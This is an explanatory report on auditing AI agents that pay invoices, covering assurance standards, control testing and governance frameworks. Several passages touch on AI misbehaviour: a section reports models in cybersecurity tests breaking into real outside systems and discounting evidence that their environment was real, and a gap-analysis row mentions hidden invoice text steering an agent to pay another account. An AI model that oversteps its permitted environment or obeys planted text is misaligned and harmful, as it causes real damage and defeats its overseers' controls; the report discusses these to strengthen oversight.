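# How to structure the audit and assurance of AI agents

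## AI agents, controls and audits: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans steps and acts through tools with limited supervision. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, while an agent can also send it, change the supplier's record and pay the supplier's bill. An organisation that gives an agent such powers will eventually have to show its board, its customers or a regulator that the agent stays within its limits.

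A governance framework is a set of rules and roles that determines who is accountable for agents, what risks are acceptable, and which controls and records must exist. Assurance is a conclusion, reasoned from evidence by someone other than the responsible party, about whether a system meets stated criteria. Auditors developed much of the vocabulary of assurance for company accounts, where people and conventional software do the work, and it applies only partly to agents.

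### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the main parts of an agent. The model, usually a large language model, interprets inputs and generates the next step. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or from outside sources. Planning turns a goal into a series of steps, and tools let the agent act on other systems, for example by writing to a database or making a payment. Protocols standardise how the agent exchanges messages with its tools and with other agents. An agent usually also has controls, such as access limits and human approvals, and a log of its actions. Different organisations may be responsible for different parts. The provider supplies the model or the whole agent, and the deployer puts the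 agent to use.

An agent's action-space is distinct from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and permissions, such as whether it can only read a database or also write to it, and whether it can reach systems outside the organisation. Its autonomy is how freely it decides, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action; work alongside the agent and approve significant steps; approve only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount; or simply observe, perhaps with an audit afterwards.

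An agent with wide autonomy and read-only access can mislead its users but cannot move money. Even an agent that follows a rigid script can do serious damage if the script is wrong and the agent has access to the bank account. Auditors have to assess autonomy and permissions differently, because anyone with access to the settings can inspect an agent's permissions, but auditors can only see how it uses its autonomy by observing its behaviour.

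### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to pay suppliers. For each invoice, the agent finds the purchase order, which records what the company ordered and at what price, and the goods receipt, which records what the warehouse received. It compares the three documents line by line, which accountants call a three-way match. If they agree and the invoice is for $10,000 or less, the agent pays it without approval. If they agree but the invoice is for more than $10,000, the agent asks someone in the finance department for approval and waits for an answer. An invoice that doesn't match stays unpaid until a person resolves it.

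Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They place a system that reads and matches invoices with no approval in between near the top of the scale. They place a program that scores applications for a human to decide on at the bottom, and think a conventional audit of the model is enough for it. The payments agent sits high on the scale for small invoices and lower for large ones.

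*AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests agents on this kind of work. One task requires an agent to match six supplier invoices and post only those that match in full. In one variant, the goods receipt changes to show rejected units as the agent first reads it, so an invoice that would have matched no longer does. In another, the accounting system responds to the first posting with "submitted", and only the ledger shows what happened. An auditor of the payments agent would face both problems. Whether a match was correct depends on what the records showed at the time, and the agent's report that it has paid an invoice does not prove that it has.

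### What an assurance engagement is

A formal examination of this agent would be an assurance engagement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the general international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, and it defines the elements of an engagement. The subject matter here is the company's controls over the agent's payments, and the criteria are the benchmarks used to measure them. The auditor gathers enough evidence of appropriate quality and gives a written conclusion for the intended users, who want to rely on it. The auditor is separate from the responsible party, in this case the finance managers who run the agent.

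An auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on whether the subject matter meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement. The phrase "the auditor found nothing wrong" could refer to either level, so readers need to know which one the auditor gave.

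*The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), requires subject matter that can be evaluated consistently against the criteria. The criterion "The agent pays suppliers responsibly" would not meet this requirement, because two auditors could look at the same payments and disagree. A criterion that would meet it is "No payment above $10,000 leaves the bank before an authorised person has approved it."

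An auditor can come from inside the organisation. ICAEW treats management and the board as two parties within one organisation, so an internal auditor can examine the managers' work on the board's behalf. Internal auditors call this division the three lines, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has included a revised version of the model in its official pronouncements, the *Statements of Position*, since July 2026. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the first line runs the operation and owns its risks, the second provides specialist guidance, monitoring and challenge, and the third is internal audit. In the example, these are the accounts department, the risk and compliance staff, and the internal auditors. The IIA's 2020 paper, which the revision replaced, described second-line staff as never fully independent of management,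 whatever their reporting line. A compliance team that wrote the $10,000 rule can usefully check whether the agent follows it, but the team would be checking its own rule.

### Controls and how they fail

A control is a rule, technical limit, check or review meant to prevent or detect a specific failure. Its control objective is a testable statement of what it must achieve. The company in the example needs at least two objectives. It must pay only for goods it ordered and received, at the agreed price, and an authorised person must approve every purchase above $10,000 before payment.

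Auditors of American listed companies examine controls over financial reporting under *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standard distinguishes design effectiveness, which is whether a control would meet its objective if it ran as intended, from operating effectiveness, which is whether it did run as intended throughout the period examined.

Three mishaps at the company show why the separation matters. In the first, a control is missing. Nobody checks changes to suppliers' bank details, so a fraudster who alters them receives correctly matched payments. In the second, the control runs as written but is badly designed. Its $10,000 limit applies to each invoice separately, so when a supplier bills an $18,000 order as two $9,000 invoices, the agent pays both without seeking approval. In the third, the control is well designed but does not run.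 A software update switches off the approval check for two days, and the agent pays a $14,000 invoice without asking.

The PCAOB classes both a missing control and a badly designed one as design deficiencies. Both leave a control gap, which is a risk or obligation that no adequate control covers. Further testing of the $10,000 check would only confirm that the check runs, and would not close the gap created by split invoices.

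Bad design can be hard to notice from inside the process. *TRACE* (2026) gives an illustrative case of an accounts-payable agent handling a $45,000 invoice. The agent's written procedure required procurement review only from $50,000, but the company's current policy, dated October 2024, set the limit at $25,000. The supplier's record was flagged for procurement review, and the purchase order showed procurement approval as pending. The procedure did not tell the agent to check the flag, and the agent treated the match as satisfied. A test of whether the agent followed its procedure would have found nothing wrong.

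PCAOB requires the auditor to test a control directly, not infer that it works from an absence of errors in the accounts. A year without a wrong payment may mean only that no supplier sent a wrong invoice. The auditor therefore samples the population, here all payments above $10,000, and looks for exceptions, which are tested cases where the control did not work as specified. The auditor can question staff, watch the process, inspect documents or re-perform the control. PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from the least evidence ordinarily provided to the most, and questioning alone is never enough. An exception does not necessarily mean the control is ineffective, because the aim is reasonable assurance, not absolute assurance.

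Auditors often judge the design of a control with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin into the accounts. With an agent, this depends on the evidence chain, the linked records that let a reviewer trace an action from its request, through rules and approvals, to its effect. For a $14,000 invoice, the chain would hold the three documents as they stood when the agent read them, the versions of the model and instructions, the result of the match, the request for approval, who approved it and when, and the bank's confirmation. Without the version of the goods receipt that the agent read, a reviewer could not later establish whether the match was right.

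An organisation is audit-ready when it has defined its controls, owners and evidence and can retrieve them before an auditor asks. Its controls may still have failed. For example, the organisation might produce every record within the hour, and the records might show that an approval check had been off since June.

### Where agents strain the usual assumptions

Conventional software gives the same result each time it processes the same input, and audit practice relies on this. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, if the controls over the underlying IT systems work. An agent is also automated, but it may give a different result when it repeats a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that succeeds once may fail when the same task runs again. A single success is therefore weak evidence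 that the agent will succeed the next time. If an auditor re-performs an agent's task and gets a different answer, that alone does not show whether the original was wrong.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the results of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, varied over five runs of each task. Its score for consistency of outcome is the average, over all tasks, of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, because the score measures repeatability, not correctness. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a varying order, which makes it harder to audit them against a fixed procedure. In simulated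 customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules, although the newest models broke the rules markedly less often. The tasks came from customer service and general research, so the scores do not transfer directly to more regular work such as matching invoices.

Some of this variation is harmless. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which deals with financial workflows, distinguishes changes of wording from changes of fact. Reporting $1.05 million instead of $1.00 million is an error, however similar the surrounding sentences are. Parts of the payments system need not vary at all. IMDA describes most business deployments as hybrids of fixed rules and some autonomy, and if ordinary code in the payment tool blocks every unapproved payment above $10,000, an auditor can test that block like any other automated control. But a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions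 is subject to the same variation as everything else the model does. The matching of invoices to orders can also vary whenever the agent has to judge whether "24 ctn A4 80g" on an invoice is the "120 reams of copier paper" on the order.

That judgement also has no obvious human owner. The PCAOB has auditors consider whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do so. When a clerk accepts the cartons as reams, the auditor can check the clerk's authority and training and ask for the reasoning. When the agent accepts them, one person wrote the instructions, another company supplied the model, and a manager answers for the result, but none of them looked at the invoice. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from the committee behind a widely used internal-control framework, calls for a named owner for each AI tool.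 Naming an owner settles who is accountable, but not whose competence the auditor should assess.

An audit of a year's payments also assumes that much the same process ran all year, or that someone recorded the changes. PCAOB lists changes to a control since the last audit as a factor in that control's risk, and COSO warns that models, prompts and data can change rapidly, sometimes without visible notice. If the provider updates the model in March and the company rewrites the instructions in July, three different systems made the year's payments, and a sample from January is poor evidence about August. The procedure in *TRACE* failed for the opposite reason, because it stayed the same when the policy around it changed.

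Companies have long divided payment work among employees. One clerk records the invoice, another approves it and a third releases the money, so a fraud usually needs two people to collude. A single agent can do all three jobs. Some designers split the work again among several agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), for example, describes a system with separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them, proposing payments and executing them. Whether this restores the old protection depends on what the agents have in common. If all four use the same model and one administrator can rewrite all their instructions, one mistake or dishonest change can pass through every stage. COSO recommends a different split, between the people who can configure the AI and those who approve its outputs. Such substitutes have some precedent, since the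 PCAOB accepts alternative controls in small companies with too few staff to divide duties, if the auditor finds that the controls work.

### The question in dispute

A company with a payments agent could put most of its effort into governance by naming an owner, writing down the limits, controlling changes to the model and instructions, and keeping the evidence chain complete. Each step eases one of the strains above, and without them an auditor would have no objectives to test against and no records to test. But a company could do all of this and still have an approval check that lets split invoices through or stops running after an update, and it might not find out until someone tested the check. Testing costs money, and its results quickly become outdated when the system keeps changing. The dispute is over how much assurance a good governance framework can provide by itself, and how much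 must come from testing the controls separately.

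## The view that governance frameworks should make agents ready for audit

The case for putting governance first starts from the fact that auditors cannot recover evidence that nobody recorded when the agent acted. For example, if the payments agent matches an invoice in March and the warehouse corrects the goods receipt in April, an auditor who arrives the following January can check the match only if the accounting system kept the March version of the receipt.

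Unlike a clerk, who might remember the invoice, the agent has nothing from March except what someone stored. If the auditor asks it to explain the payment now, the model will generate a new explanation. The reasoning it wrote out at the time would be more useful, but IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did, so the auditor needs records of the inputs and actions.

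Companies also have to set limits and assign accountability in advance. An unapproved payment of $12,000 is an exception only if someone had already set a limit below that amount. If the company sets its limit after a loss, the auditor has no criterion for judging payments from earlier months. And if no manager accepted the risk of letting the agent pay small invoices alone, each department can later claim that another was responsible for the decision.

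Early limits also leave less to test. If the payments agent cannot edit supplier records, the auditor only has to confirm that restriction, not test how well the agent edits them.

### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework built on this reasoning. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, called it the world's first framework to give companies comprehensive guidance on deploying agents responsibly. IMDA wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 adds advice on managing changes and on checking whether human approvers still pay attention.

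The framework has four dimensions. An organisation should first assess the risks and limit them by choosing suitable uses and restricting what the agent can access. It should make people meaningfully accountable, which includes dividing duties among its own teams and its suppliers. It should apply technical controls and processes throughout the agent's life. It should also enable users to act responsibly by telling them what the agent can do and training those who oversee it. IMDA treats the four as a cycle, so an organisation that finds an anomaly in monitoring should return to its risk assessment.

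To make agents traceable, IMDA recommends that each have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. A person, a department or a supervising agent should be accountable for each agent. The organisation should keep all identities and permissions in one central system and record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who is not allowed to change suppliers' bank details should not be able to have the payments agent change them. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or creates further agents to help it.

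Before deployment, the organisation should test whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, uses the right tools in the right order and copes with errors. IMDA wants these tests to cover the whole workflow as well as the result. A good test of the payments agent would therefore catch a run in which it paid the correct amount without opening the goods receipt. The organisation should repeat the tests on varied data, in conditions close to real use. If several agents work together, it should also test them as a group.

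Once the agent is running, monitoring should prioritise high-risk activity such as financial transactions. IMDA recommends setting alert thresholds and deciding in advance which alerts should halt the agent until a person has reviewed them. It also wants organisations to audit the human approvers. Organisations can track how often approvers reject or modify the agent's actions and how long each review takes, since a low rate or very short reviews may indicate rubber-stamping. Measuring review time requires early planning, because the approval system has to record when each request appeared as well as when the approver answered it.

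### NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and covers AI of every kind. It has four functions: under Govern, a company sets policies and roles; under Map, it establishes the context and identifies risks; under Measure, it assesses those risks; and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. A company that followed the framework would have an inventory of its AI systems, documented tests and a process for retiring systems safely. The framework gives less help than IMDA does with problems particular to agents, such as delegated authority and the order of tool calls.

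ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation directs its AI work. It requires internal audits at planned intervals, and an outside body can certify an organisation against it. Because the certificate covers only the management system, it gives customers some reason to believe that the organisation assesses risks and follows up problems, but it is not an opinion on whether the payments agent obtained approval for every large invoice last year.

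The EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and who verified the result. The wording summarised here is from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

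Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An annual audit usually covers a full year, so a provider that kept logs for only six months could give an auditor its design documents in January, but not the logs from the previous spring.

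These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin have a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. Since agents change often, providers will need change records to show whether their systems still qualify.

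The high-risk rules cover listed uses such as recruitment and judging individuals' creditworthiness, so they would probably apply to a company's agent for screening job applicants but not to its agent for paying suppliers. Any duty to keep records for the payments agent would come mainly from accounting law, contracts and the company's own policy.

### The payments agent from inventory to retirement

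To make the frameworks easier to compare with an auditor's needs, the table applies them to the payments agent and lists possible evidence and owners. It broadly follows IMDA's sample division of duties, in which senior leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, and security staff protect it.

| Stage | Evidence to keep | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Register entry with the agent's identity, model, tools, permissions and responsible manager | IT security |
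| Risk assessment | Each risk, its rating, the control that addresses it and the risk that remains | Head of accounts payable, with advice from risk staff |
| Design | Control objectives, instructions, permission settings and the list of events to log | Product team |
| Approval | Signed decision stating the version, limits and accepted risks | Finance director |
| Release | Test cases and results, the version tested, and each decision to widen use | Product team for tests, head of accounts payable for decisions |
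| Change | What changed and when, who approved it, and what the team retested | Product team, with the finance director approving new limits |
| Retirement | Proof that access has ended, a list of unfinished invoices, and archived records | IT security for access, accounts department for records |

The inventory helps an auditor establish the population. If a regional office runs a second payments agent that nobody registered, a sample drawn from the first agent's log will omit all of the second agent's payments. The auditor can compare the inventory with the bank's list of payments and ask which system made each one.

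In the risk assessment, the head of accounts payable should consider how much harm an error could do and how likely it is. The payments agent rates fairly high on both under IMDA's factors, because payments are hard to reverse and the agent reads documents from outside the company, which could contain text designed to manipulate it. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, assessed each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

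The most important design decision is whether to enforce the $10,000 limit in software or state it in the agent's instructions. IMDA prefers software enforcement, especially for high-risk actions. In another of its case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt. An auditor could compare each month's transfer with what a named person approved beforehand.

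The finance director's approval should apply to a particular version of the agent. Otherwise the signature could appear to cover a model and instructions the director never considered. Release can then proceed in steps, perhaps beginning with a few long-standing suppliers. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. For the payments agent, the product team would submit a $14,000 invoice without approval and keep the record of the refusal.

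IMDA suggests matching the review of a change to its risk, with a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements. That example fits the payments agent poorly, because if the agent's instructions explain how to convert cartons into reams, changing one sentence can change which invoices it pays. The company would do better to classify a change, however small, by the control it affects.

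Retirement is easy to neglect because the agent no longer does anything, but its credentials may still work, and someone else could use them. The accounts department also needs to find any invoices the agent left unfinished and keep the records for as long as auditors or tax authorities may ask for them.

### A gap analysis

Kale (2026) observes in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* that companies using agents probably already have some controls, such as human approval, logging or role-based access. A gap analysis checks whether those controls cover the risks. The company lists its risks and obligations, writes a control objective for each, and compares these objectives with its existing controls to find gaps.

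Assume that the company has already dealt with split invoices and unchecked changes to bank details. Part of its analysis might look like this.

| Risk | Existing control | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays for goods that never arrived | Three-way match | Control in place |
| The agent pays more than $10,000 on an order without approval | The payment tool blocks the payment | Control in place |
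| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay a different account | The tool pays only the account on the supplier's record | Control in place |
| A new model matches invoices less accurately | The product team retests before changing the model | Control in place |
| The agent pays the same invoice twice | None | Control gap |

The last risk, paying an invoice twice, is easy to miss because the other controls seem to cover it. Suppose the agent sends a $6,000 payment and the bank's confirmation arrives late. The agent concludes that the payment failed and sends it again. The invoice still matches the order and the receipt, and the amount is still below the limit, so the match and the payment block both work as specified and allow the second payment.

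To close the gap, the head of accounts payable adopts the objective "The company pays each invoice no more than once." The product team changes the payment tool to block and log any attempt at a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number. Until the change is live, a person must approve every such attempt.

The table now has a control on every line, but the new control may still be inadequate. If a supplier sends invoice 1043 again as "INV-1043", the tool will treat it as a different invoice. A gap analysis can show that a control is missing, but someone has to test the control to find out whether it works. The analysis also covers only the risks that someone thought to list. IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which security staff work out step by step how an attacker might compromise the system. This should add risks to the list, though it is better suited to finding attacks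 than ordinary mistakes such as a repeated payment.

### A benchmark of thirteen frameworks

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) examines whether existing audit and assurance frameworks can handle large numbers of fast-changing agents. The researchers, at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, searched the literature and found 20,973 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they read 124 works in full and rejected 111, mainly because these were about using AI to perform audits. Thirteen frameworks remained, including NIST's.

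The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. At level 0, a framework leaves the process undefined, and at level 1 it relies on documents and checklists. Level 2 adds a structure of risks, controls or roles, but people still gather the evidence by hand. At level 3, the framework specifies evidence in machine-readable form. At level 4, it supports continuous, automated assurance, and at level 5 it lets organisations share results and lets software agents carry out audits.

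A framework earned points only for what it supplied. Advice to keep a risk register did not count unless the framework also provided a template or a data structure for one. The table shows some of the scores.

| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapAI, a procedure for assessing conformity with the EU AI Act | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
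| ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ITAF, professional standards for IT auditors | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hybrid-DLT, which stores audit logs on a blockchain | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| TAIP, the researchers' own proposal | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Lupo and colleagues sorted the thirteen frameworks into three groups. Process-heavy frameworks such as CapAI define the stages of an audit but rely on documents for evidence. Principle-heavy ones such as NIST's and ALTAI organise risks and principles without defining how to carry out an audit. Technical ones such as Hybrid-DLT collect evidence continuously but provide no standard for judging it. None of the thirteen combined governance, operations and audit into one working system.

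The researchers scored their own proposal, a method for continuous assurance, on the scale they had built, and it was the only one to reach level 4 in all three areas. They acknowledge that the scale's design could favour their proposal, but reply that their rules demand concrete material. The rules make the scoring stricter, but level 4 consists of the features that the proposal was meant to have, so its high score is weak evidence that it works better. The grouping of frameworks is also less reliable than it appears, because the discussion places SMACTR, an internal audit procedure, among the process-heavy frameworks, while the table of scores places it among the principle-heavy ones.

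The scale measures readiness for automated assurance, so a framework with a low score may still prepare a company for an ordinary audit. Auditors have long worked with evidence that people collect by hand, which is why a set of professional standards for auditors could score 0, 0 and 2. The scale also caps the audit score at 2 when governance or operations scores are low, which partly explains why no existing framework has a higher audit score.

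The scores of 0 are more informative because the cap cannot explain them. Six of the thirteen frameworks, including NIST's, scored 0 for audit. A company could follow one of these six carefully and still have little idea how an auditor would reach a conclusion from its records. The benchmark covers only frameworks from 2020 to 2024, so it excludes Singapore's and does not show whether newer ones do better. It also omits ISO/IEC 42001.

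### What the frameworks leave open

Singapore's framework is closer to what an auditor needs than NIST's because it describes what to test in an agent, but it does not provide a test procedure. IMDA recommends running tests many times without suggesting a number. It recommends regular audits of human approvals without giving an interval, a sample size or a rejection rate that should cause concern. The framework's alert thresholds are meant to stop an agent that is misbehaving now, and do not specify how many past exceptions would make a control ineffective.

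In the case studies, companies work out the details themselves. At Dayos, a reviewer examines a cross-section of the company's automated requests every two weeks, but the case study doesn't include the size of the cross-section or the result that would lead Dayos to withdraw the agent's autonomy. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, wrote a more exact procedure for an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited. Testers used seven user accounts across four business areas to check whether people could obtain information they had no right to see. They logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden areas, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. Another auditor could repeat much of that work, but it covers only data access at one company.

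EU law also leaves much of the detail to the provider. Under the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, providers of high-risk systems must document their test procedures and how often they carry them out. They must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act does not set the figure. A deployer could use the declared figure as a criterion, although the provider may have measured it on easier cases than the deployer's own. European standards are supposed to add more detail, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which is kept up to date.

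There is good reason for national frameworks not to set a tolerable error rate, since no single figure would suit every use. A rate that is acceptable for an agent that summarises meetings would be reckless for one that pays invoices. But someone has to set a figure for each use. If an auditor finds two unapproved payments among forty large ones, neither the Singapore framework nor NIST's gives a rule for deciding whether the control has failed.

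The company can write that rule itself. Beside each control objective, it can state the test method, the number of cases to test, and the number of exceptions it will accept. The argument for early records applies here too, because managers who choose a threshold after seeing the results can easily choose one the agent has already met.

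## The view that each control should be tested for design and operation

A threshold that managers set in advance helps only if someone later tests the control against it. Auditors argue that a policy shows what an organisation intended, but that only a test against a precise objective can show whether the control works. The payments agent's model, instructions, permissions and payment tool can all come to differ from the company's policy without anyone intending it.

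Policies also come from the people being audited, so reading them shows only what the finance managers believe about their controls. A test can prove those beliefs wrong. If the auditor submits a $14,000 invoice without approval and the tool pays it, the control has failed, however well the policy is written.

Separate tests of design and operation also help the company decide what to repair. A badly designed control needs a new design, but one that has stopped running may only need someone to switch it back on and find out why nobody noticed. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021 draft, finalized in 2022) also covers whether controls produce the desired outcome. An approval check could run on every large payment and still achieve little if the list of approvers included the whole department.

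### A safeguard that was not in force

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

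A reviewer who checked only the tests' design might well have found the isolation adequate. Someone who tried to open an outside website from inside the test environment could have found the fault in minutes. Anthropic also faulted the models, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so an organisation can't count on an agent to notice a failed safeguard and stop.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. (Since an executive order in September, US agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The practices include verifying containment before agents resume activity after an incident, and validating the monitors that watch them. It makes sense to verify containment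 before the first run too, and after every change to the network.

These were tests of hacking ability, and a payments agent has a much narrower reach. But a company could make the same kind of mistake by connecting a test copy of its agent to the live bank account.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Auditors need criteria to test against, and COSO offers some in its guidance on generative AI, in which it includes agents. COSO released the guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance sorts AI systems into eight types by what they do, because product names change too quickly to be a useful guide, and suggests controls for each type. The table gives one example and one control per type.

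| Capability type | Example | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Takes details from customers' emails | A person reviews fields that the AI extracted with low confidence |
| Data transformation and integration | Applies standard product categories to data from several online shops | Automated tests cover every transformation rule |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matches supplier invoices to purchase orders | The AI posts an item alone only above a validated confidence threshold |
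| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks and escalates exceptions | Staff simulate changes to the workflow before release |
| Judgement, forecasting and insight generation | Predicts customer demand | Staff test forecasts against past results |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Scans sensor data for signs of equipment failure | Two people control any change to the detection rules |
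| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condenses new privacy regulations | A person reviews summaries meant for strategic or outside use |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writes code that a programmer then reviews | Someone verifies output before it enters official records |

The payments agent belongs to at least three of these types. It extracts data from invoices, matches the invoices to orders, and carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. The company should therefore draw on the controls for all three.

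COSO's controls for autonomous task execution fit the payments agent poorly because they deal mostly with routing, or deciding who receives each piece of work. Under these controls, staff should simulate routing changes, several people should approve them, and users should be able to see the reason for each routing decision. In COSO's example, an AI system sends an audit file to a junior employee by mistake, but an agent that can spend money could do much more serious harm.

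The controls for transaction processing are more useful. The agent should post an item by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold, and should send everything else to a person, along with enough context for them to decide. The company should lock the agent's configuration, require several people to approve any change, and periodically repeat some reconciliations by hand.

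The confidence threshold needs its own test. COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong, so a threshold of 95% protects the company only if matches above it are almost always correct. The product team can check this by running the agent on invoices for which people have already worked out the right answers.

COSO describes its controls as minimum expectations but also calls the examples in its appendix illustrative, and Deloitte advises against treating the guidance as a prescriptive rulebook. For each capability type, COSO lists controls, metrics and typical documents, but no steps for testing the controls. An auditor can easily turn "lock configurations" into a testable objective, but still has to decide who should try to change a locked setting, with which account, and what counts as a pass.

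COSO lists five ways to check how well AI controls perform. People can review outputs, either repeating the work in full or sampling exceptions. The company can also run the system on prepared cases, compare its outputs with those of other models or simpler algorithms, monitor them for anomalies, or commission an outside review. These methods differ in strength. For example, two models may agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with answers that people have checked.

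### When management relies on an AI system's output

The evidence that COSO expects depends on whether management relies on the AI system. Management relies on the system when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the system's output. Management is not relying on the system if the system only suggests matches and the control's owner repeats the matching, for all items or a sample, and documents the review.

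When management relies on the output, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version. The company should also be able to explain how it chose its sample and resolved any exceptions, and it should keep enough evidence to support conclusions about both design and operation. If management does not rely on the output, the company may be able to keep less. Deloitte advises managers to agree early with their internal and external auditors on what evidence will be enough.

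Nobody looks at the documents before the payments agent pays an invoice of $10,000 or less, so if the company counts the agent's match as evidence that its payment controls work, it relies on the agent for all of these payments. It also relies on the agent for larger invoices if the approver sees the word "matched" and clicks "approve" without opening and comparing the invoice, the order and the receipt. An ordinary approval log would show the same name and time whether or not the approver compared them, so the company would also have to record which documents the approver opened.

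A weakness of COSO's example is that it seems to count as non-reliance a case where the control's owner repeats 20 matches out of 2,000, although nobody has checked the other 1,980. A cautious company would keep the fuller records for all 2,000.

### The AI Controls Matrix, NIST's overlays and SOC 2 reports

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that writes security guidance, publishes a much longer list. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with auditing guidelines and a 320-item questionnaire. The matrix assigns objectives to different parties, such as the model provider, the application provider and the customer. An organisation can submit its own assessment to the alliance's public registry as Level 1, or pass a third-party audit for Level 2. Only Level 2 is assurance, because at Level 1 the organisation assesses itself.

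The matrix supplies much of the operational detail that governance frameworks leave out. In the alliance's own comparison, 110 of the 247 objectives have no counterpart in NIST's AI risk guidance and 85 have none in the EU AI Act. Only 5 have none in ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard only partly covers another 97. Bregkou notes that many of these gaps are deliberate, since NIST covers matters such as data centre security in other publications.

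One of those publications is SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents, but NIST has not yet published a draft for agents. In a January outline covering predictive AI, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last in the series and planned to finish the series in 2027. When NIST updated the project's page in October, that outline and the original concept paper were the only overlay material there.

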